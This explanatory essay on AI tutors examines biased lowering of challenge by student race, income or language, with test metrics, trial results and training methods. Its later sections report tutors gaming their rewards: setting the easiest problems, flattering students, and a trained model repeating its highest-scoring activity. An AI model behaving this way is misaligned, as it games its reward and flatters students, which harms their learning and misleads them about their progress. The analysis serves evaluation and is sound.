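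*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says that care includes attending to their circumstances. A new passage in the Model Spec explains how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. These principles could conflict in tutoring. Applying the principle of care, a model might go easy on a student who once mentioned that her father had lost his job, although she asked for help with brackets and would learn more from a harder problem.

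OpenAI was more specific in the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec. It told models not to discriminate by protected traits when making decisions unless the law and their instructions clearly required it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI probably still wants models to follow this rule. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. One difficult case is whether to simplify an explanation for a student described as low-income, because a model can easily treat a lower expectation as kindness.

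Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to be condescending about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions. It warns against guessing a user's age from indirect or inconclusive signs, and the same caution would make sense for income. A business that builds a tutor on Claude can change much of the model's behaviour but may not use it to discriminate illegally against users. The constitution also asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which is a fairly direct rule against withholding feedback.

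Google's principles for its learning models are to inspire active learning, manage cognitive load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity and deepen metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking). "Adapt to the learner" is compatible with all three views in this debate, because people disagree about which facts about a student the tutor should adapt to.

The companies' study modes are more concrete. ChatGPT's asked students for their goals or grade level and assumed 10th grade if they didn't say. Google's sample prompt for a test-preparation tutor similarly tells the tutor to ask for the subject and level, start with simple questions and make them harder after correct answers. Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode, both from 2025, rely heavily on open questions, such as how the student would approach the problem.

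Asking how a student would start on 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 takes longer than asking what grade they're in, but it reveals much more, because ninth-graders vary widely in what they know. Neither ChatGPT's instructions nor Google's sample prompt asks about race or family income. But ChatGPT's study mode could use memory, so a remark the student made about money months earlier might still affect the lesson.

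### Three cases

Suppose a public school's database sends the tutor a student's race, and the tutor gives a Black student 2x = 18 but would give a white student with the same answers the harder 4 + 2x = 18. If a designer wrote a rule to do this, the rule violates Title VI, even if the designer meant well or the averages behind it are accurate. European and British law would forbid it too. If a language model made the adjustment unprompted, an American student might struggle to prove intent, whereas under British law the only question is whether race was the reason. The school could have avoided the dispute by not sending the student's race to the tutor.

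Now suppose the tutor has only the name Lakisha and makes the same change. A designer who sorts students by name in order to sort them by race has discriminated intentionally, just as if they had used race directly. If the model picked up the association in training and nobody noticed, the case under American law is much weaker than it was two years ago. Particle's *Justice Department Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Effective Immediately*, a news aggregator's summary, says that statistical disparities may still help to prove intent. A lawyer could therefore use a paired test with dozens of names, but would probably also need to show that the school or company knew.

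European law is better suited to such cases. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered a complaint against a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six metres up, out of reach, in a mostly Roma district. The complainant ran a shop there and was not Roma, but the Court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too because she suffered from the same measure. By that reasoning, a better-off student could also complain if a tutor underestimated them because of their postcode and its treatment of that postcode was based on ethnicity.

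In the third case, a student asks the tutor for simpler English. Under both the law and the developers' rules, the tutor should help. It can give her the plain version of the taxi problem, with the $4 charge still in it. If it also drops the charge, it makes the problem less challenging when she asked only for simpler English, and if it does so only for students with foreign names, the second case applies. Her English may be much better next year, so a tutor that remembers her request should occasionally offer her the formal version and see how she does.

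## How to test and train a tutor for the right level of challenge

A company can run a paired test on its tutor before the first student logs in, rather than wait for a lawyer to run one. It needs to measure the problems the tutor sets, how students do on them and what the tutor writes about their mistakes. A reading grade isn't enough, because a tutor can make the taxi problem easier by removing the $4 charge without changing the reading grade.

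### Measuring challenge

Suppose a tester sorts equations into levels. 3x = 12 is level 1, 4 + 2x = 18 is level 2, 3(2x + 4) = 18 is level 3, and an equation with brackets on both sides is level 4. The tester gives the tutor the same work under two descriptions, A and B, and notes the level of the next problem each time. Over n pieces of work, the difference in challenge is

D = sum of (level under A − level under B) / n.

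Say A is "low-income" and B is "high-income". Out of ten pairs, the tutor gives the low-income student a problem one level lower than the high-income student's in three, one level higher in one, and at the same level in six. Then D = (−3 + 1) / 10 = −0.2 levels. The levels should be based on how often real students solve each problem, because a language model's difficulty labels can be wrong.

D shows whether a tutor treats two students alike, but not whether the work suits either of them. An auditor can check that with real answers, using three figures for each group: the success rate the tutor was meant to aim for, the rate it predicted and the rate students achieved. They are related by

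actual − intended = (actual − predicted) + (predicted − intended).

Suppose the tutor should set problems that students solve 73% of the time, but low-income students solve 81% of theirs. If the tutor predicted 73%, it underestimated them by about 0.45 units on the ability scale, and its learner model needs fixing. If it predicted 81%, its estimate was right but it set problems that were too easy, so the fault is in the rule that picks problems. An audit that only compares predictions with results would miss this second fault. A group average can also hide errors that cancel out. If the stronger half of a group solves 90% of its problems and the weaker half 56%, the average is still 73%, so the auditor should split each group by earlier results.

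Another useful measure is the number of right answers a student needs to escape a low starting estimate. Some tutors update their estimate of ability much as chess federations update a player's rating:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (result − predicted chance),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K sets the size of the steps. If the tutor always picks problems with a predicted chance of s, each right answer raises the estimate by K × (1 − s). A student whose estimate is d units too low therefore needs

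N = d / (K × (1 − s))

right answers in a row. With K = 0.4, a 73% target and an estimate one unit too low, N is 9.3, so the student needs ten. A student whose estimate is one unit too high needs only four wrong answers to bring it down. Ten is also optimistic, because the underestimated student will sometimes slip, and each slip cancels nearly three right answers. On average, she will need about eleven problems just to halve the error. If the tutor aimed for 50% instead, five right answers in a row would correct it completely.

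A language-model tutor may have no such formula, so the tester has to count how many correct answers it takes to reach grade-level work under each description. The tester starts the tutor on an easy problem and answers everything correctly. A tutor that has not reached grade-level work after twenty correct answers has failed, whatever the description.

For essays, the tester can measure feedback withholding directly. Two teachers list the substantive faults in an essay before they see any feedback on it. Then

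W = (faults named without the description − faults named with it) / faults listed.

If the teachers list five faults, and the tutor names four when the prompt doesn't describe the writer but only two when it describes the writer as Black, W = (4 − 2) / 5 = 0.4. The list should leave out spelling and grammar. Otherwise a tutor could replace a comment on a missing argument with one on verb tenses, as models tended to do for English learners, and W would still be 0. The teachers should count only comments that tell the student what to fix, since "you could perhaps say a little more" is easy to ignore.

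Unrequested simplification means plainer wording for a student who did not ask for it. Over n pairs,

U = (pairs where only A gets plainer wording − pairs where only B does) / n.

Suppose that in 46 of 200 pairs only the low-income student gets plainer wording, and in 20 only the high-income student does. Then U = (46 − 20) / 200 = 0.13. If the tutor were equally likely to use plainer wording for either student, a split at least this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand tests.

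### How many pairs a test needs

A tester should first decide how small a difference matters. A D of −0.1 means, for example, that the tutor sets a problem one level lower in one extra case out of ten. That is easy to miss in a single lesson, but a student who does a thousand problems in a year would get about a hundred easier ones.

Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation (σ) of 1 level. The average of n differences then varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√n, known as the standard error. To count as significant at the usual 5% threshold, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So to detect a shift of δ, the tester needs

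n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)² = (2.8 × 1 / 0.1)² = 784 pairs.

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many pairs, or 3,136. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 150 questions in each science. With that many pairs, a test of this kind can reliably detect only shifts of 0.23 levels or more.

Testing many descriptions at once also produces false alarms. With eight descriptions and five measures, there are 40 comparisons, and about two will look significant by chance at the 5% threshold. Dividing that threshold by 40 prevents most of these false alarms but raises the number of pairs needed for each comparison to about 1,660.

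A test that finds no difference is reassuring only if it used enough pairs. If D is exactly 0 after 784 pairs, the margin of error is ±0.07, which rules out a shift of 0.1. After 100 pairs, the margin would be ±0.2, so the tutor could still be setting noticeably easier work for one group.

The tester should start a new conversation for each reply, with the tutor's memory switched off, and hide the descriptions from whoever scores the replies. Some pairs should use the same description twice, to show how much replies differ by chance. The test also needs a wide range of problems, because a result based on many replies to a few problems might apply only to those problems. Tan and colleagues found that their results varied between two essay topics. When the descriptions covered attainment, learning needs or motivation, 63% to 72% of the most distinctive words in the feedback were the same on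 both topics. When they covered race or sex, only 24% to 38% were the same, although many of the other words were near-synonyms.

### When equal replies are wrong

A tutor that sends everyone the same reply would score a perfect 0 on D, W and U, even if it sent a spoken hint to a deaf student. Replies should be identical only when the two versions of a pair give no reason for a difference, so a good test also includes pairs that do give a reason.

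| What differs between the two versions | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| One says "low-income", the other "high-income" | Nothing | Everything |
| One student says long problems are hard for her to read | The wording, or an offer to read the problem aloud | The equation she has to set up |
| One student says he is deaf, and the usual hint is spoken | The hint appears as text | How much of the solution the hint gives away |
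| One student has just solved five harder equations | The next problem is harder | How frankly the tutor points out mistakes |

The tester should report the share of pairs handled correctly for each row instead of one overall average. If most pairs were the "low-income" kind, a tutor that ignored every stated need could still get a high average. A tutor can also get half of a case right, for instance by simplifying the taxi problem's wording but also dropping the $4 charge.

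Wang and colleagues similarly test whether a model can tell when group membership matters. They separate questions about facts from questions about values because failures on each need different remedies. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), omits the factual questions, since a model may get one wrong because it doesn't know the fact rather than because it ignores real differences between groups. A tutoring test can avoid the same confusion by having the student say what she finds hard. If she writes "long sentences are hard for me to read" instead of "I have dyslexia", the result depends less on what the model knows about dyslexia and more on whether it responds to her need.

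### Trials with real students

A tutor that passes all these tests may still not help students learn, or may help some groups more than others. Only a trial with real students can show whether either is true. Two large trials from 2026 report results by group, but neither settles the question.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a GPT-4o tutor to their course websites. Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the tutor. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions,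 assignments and quizzes (0.90 standard deviations less in the same-course comparison). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents had not been to college, as for other students.

The tutor itself probably didn't do this much damage. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If it harmed only its users, an average drop of 0.37 standard deviations would mean that each of them lost about 2.5, enough to take an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. Instructors may instead have run their courses differently because the tutor was there, or chance may have put tougher graders in the group with the tutor. A single tough grader affects a whole class, and there were only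 15 instructors in each group.

The tutor also did little tutoring. By default it explained things directly, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The result for first-generation students is therefore very weak evidence that a tutor taught them worse, though it is a reason to report outcomes by group. Liu and colleagues found little evidence of other differences between groups in the tutor's effects.

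A smaller experiment with 334 university students had the opposite result. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly gave some of the students an AI tutor while they prepared for a test, and paid students for good results. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own.

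*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial randomly assigned whole grades either to the usual remedial maths sessions or to sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but Khan Academy without the AI tutor seems to produce similar gains. The typical student wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

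The table shows how much more or less each group gained per term than other students. The average gain per term was 0.040 standard deviations.

| Group | Difference in gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | +0.021 | ±0.04 |
| Black students | −0.008 | ±0.04 |
| Hispanic students | −0.004 | ±0.04 |
| Students eligible for free or reduced-price meals | +0.005 | ±0.04 |
| Students in special education | +0.002 | ±0.06 |

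None of these differences is statistically significant, but the margins of error are about as large as the average gain. The trial therefore rules out large differences between groups, but one group could still have gained almost nothing.

Getting students to use a tutor may matter as much as how it treats them. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor available to 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers. Students could talk to it aloud, and it spoke Spanish and six other languages. It seems to have reached English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Students who practised more scored higher, but the amount of practice wasn't randomly assigned, so they may have scored higher because they were keener to begin with.

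### Instructions and a separate learner model

The easiest way to change a tutor is to rewrite its standing instructions. A developer could write, for example, "Begin with a grade-level problem. Choose later problems only from the student's answers. Do not simplify the wording unless the student asks for it or the answers show that reading is the difficulty." The tutor can also ask for the student's level first, as ChatGPT's study mode does. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* tests a related method, in which a model first determines whether group membership matters in the situation and then how to respond. A tutor could similarly check whether the student has stated a need before it changes anything.

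A language model may not follow such instructions, so the developer should run the paired test before and after adding them. A more dependable design uses a separate learner model to pick each equation from the student's answers alone, while the language model presents the equation and responds to the student's attempt. If the learner model never receives family income, a line about income in the prompt cannot change which equation it picks. In the Tennessee trial, students worked on Khan Academy exercises matched to their scores on the district's maths test, and Khanmigo helped them with the exercises.

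This separation has two weak points. If the language model marks the student's answers before the learner model sees them, biased marking can still make the next problem easier. In algebra, ordinary software can mark answers such as x = 1 instead. The language model can also lower the challenge after the learner model has picked the problem, for instance by ending the exercise once the student has answered a hint. The developer can prevent this by having the software move on only when the student has solved the original equation. The developer can also count the hints given under each description to see whether some students get more of them.

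### Training on pairs

A developer who can train the language model itself can use paired examples to penalise different treatment. During training, the model gets the same work with and without a description, and the total penalty is

penalty for poor teaching + λ × difference between the two replies.

The number λ sets how much equal treatment counts. One way to measure the difference in treatment is to compare how likely the model is to set each level of problem. Suppose it sets an equation with brackets on both sides 80% of the time when it has no description of the student and 60% of the time when the prompt says "low-income", and otherwise sets a simpler one. The difference is 0.2, so if λ is 0.5, the model gets an extra penalty of 0.1.

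It is better to compare each reply with the one the tutor gives when the student isn't described. If the developer instead compared replies to "low-income" and "high-income" students, the model could avoid the penalty for differences by giving the high-income student easier work. Under either comparison, the model could also avoid that penalty by setting 3x = 12 for everyone, so the penalty for poor teaching has to be large enough to discourage this. The training examples should also include students who state their needs, or the model may learn to ignore everything students say about themselves. The penalty for differences should apply only to the choice of problem and the faults the tutor points out, so that the wording can still vary where it should.

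Training a model to teach well does not by itself make it treat students alike. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with TutorRL-7B, a version that other researchers had trained further for tutoring with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn more reward. Developers who train tutors this way typically reward behavior such as withholding the answer and breaking a problem into steps. The table shows how large the gaps were between students with different descriptions, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

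| What the gap concerns | Subject | Before tutoring training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections | Physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| Tone of corrections | Chemistry | 0.159 | 0.104 |
| Giving away the answer | Chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Recognising mistakes | Physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| Recognising mistakes | Maths | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| First language, average of five behaviours | Maths | 0.069 | 0.144 |
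| First language, average of five behaviours | Chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| First language, average of five behaviours | Physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training moved bias from some behaviours to others instead of removing it. Some of these changes may be noise, but the gap for first language grew in all three subjects, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison covers only one trained model, and its figures, like those in the rest of the audit, do not show which students got more help. Still, it shows that a developer has to repeat the paired test after every round of training, including training unrelated to fairness.

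### Rewards that produce easy work and flattery

The reward used in training can lead a tutor to set problems that are too easy. Suppose a developer rewards the tutor whenever a student answers correctly. The expected reward is then the student's chance of success, which rises from 0.73 for a problem one unit below the student's ability to 0.98 for a problem four units below. The tutor therefore gets the most reward by setting the easiest problem it has, however good the student is. Rewarding the tutor for how quickly students finish would have much the same effect, and would also encourage it to give away answers.

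Training a tutor to earn high ratings from students would teach it to flatter them. "Great effort, nearly there!" is more pleasant to read than "You multiplied only the first term", so the tutor is likely to give more replies like the first. If raters expect teachers to be gentler with some students than with others, it could also learn to withhold criticism from those students. Using adult raters would not solve this, because readers in Harber's experiments had the same bias.

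A developer might therefore use a score based on educational theory, but doing so made the tutoring worse in *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026). The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro plan five activities for each of 2,000 invented learners. For each activity, Gemini chose one of four options for each of five features, such as the kind of task and the amount of support. The researchers scored each choice from −1 to 1 by how well it suited the learner's knowledge and situation. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on plans with the highest possible scores and had it redo Gemini's 30 lowest-scoring plans.

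The average score of those plans rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans had changed, rated the originals 4.46 out of 5 and the new ones 3.03. They rated eight unchanged plans about the same both times (4.39, then 4.51).

The arithmetic of the score explains much of this. A plan's score was the average of the scores of its activities:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5.

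If a plan's score is the average of its activities' scores, repeating the highest-scoring activity always gives the best result, however good the individual scores are. For example, if practice scores 0.8 for a learner and an explanation scores 0.5, one explanation followed by four rounds of practice scores 0.74, while five rounds of practice score 0.80. The trained model repeated the highest-scoring activity in every plan the researchers tested, including plans for 200 learners who were not in its training data. Real learners change as they learn, so the best activity at the start is seldom still the best by the fifth round.

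The model also stopped adapting the kind of task to the learner. It gave all 200 new learners repeated practice, whatever they already knew. Its score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall score, which was meant to measure adaptation to the learner, still rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because of gains elsewhere.

The trained model had also memorised stock phrases, and 748 of its 750 activity descriptions repeated one of them word for word. This repetition does not account for the whole drop in the educators' ratings. Educators who complained about it gave an average of 2.2, but the others gave 3.2, still far below the original 4.46. The score itself may not have measured good teaching very well. Before the training, it had no clear relation to the educators' ratings, though nearly all of those ratings were 4 or 5, so a relation would have been hard to see. When the researchers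 changed the score so that the imagined learner made progress during the plan, the trained model's advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend publishing an example of what would get a perfect score, so that everyone can see whether it is good teaching. This is sensible for measures of challenge too. A tutor can get D = 0 by setting everyone 3x = 12, and W = 0 by never criticising anyone. It can minimise the number of answers needed to escape a low estimate by moving every student up after one lucky guess. A developer who trains a tutor on some of these measures should therefore reserve others for testing. The researchers also recommend measuring adaptation by changing one fact about a learner and checking how the tutor's decision changes, which is how pairs with a stated need work.

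### Rewarding what students can do later

The best reward for a tutor is based on what students can do later without help. A developer could test students before a lesson and again a week after it, and reward the tutor for their improvement. Suppose students of an easy tutor solve 95% of their practice problems but only 45% of the problems on the later test, while students of a demanding tutor solve 73% in practice and 60% later. If both groups started at the same level, the demanding tutor would earn the higher reward, even though rewarding right answers during practice would have favoured the easy one.

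Real students can show this kind of reversal. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a larger experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students practised maths with or without AI help. A week later, they took a test on both the topic they had practised and one they had not. During practice, students with AI help attempted fewer questions but got more of them right. This could mean that they learned more or that they got too much help, so the later test is needed to distinguish the two.

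Later performance is a slow and noisy reward. Detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations in scores between two versions of a tutor, roughly the yearly gain in Tennessee, takes about 4,400 students per version by the same calculation as for paired tests. Accounting for students' earlier scores can reduce that number considerably. A developer could train the tutor on simulated students instead, but Zhao and colleagues caution that these differ from real ones in the mistakes they make, how long they persist and when they ask for help. A tutor trained this way may learn what works on simulated students rather than real ones.

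An average improvement can also hide students who improve very little. If a tutor's reward depends on the average, it may concentrate on the students whose scores are easiest to raise and give the others work that does little for them. The developer should compare improvement across groups, and within each group among students who started at the same level. The test has to include grade-level problems, because a test containing only problems like 3x = 12 would not show the benefit of teaching students to expand brackets.
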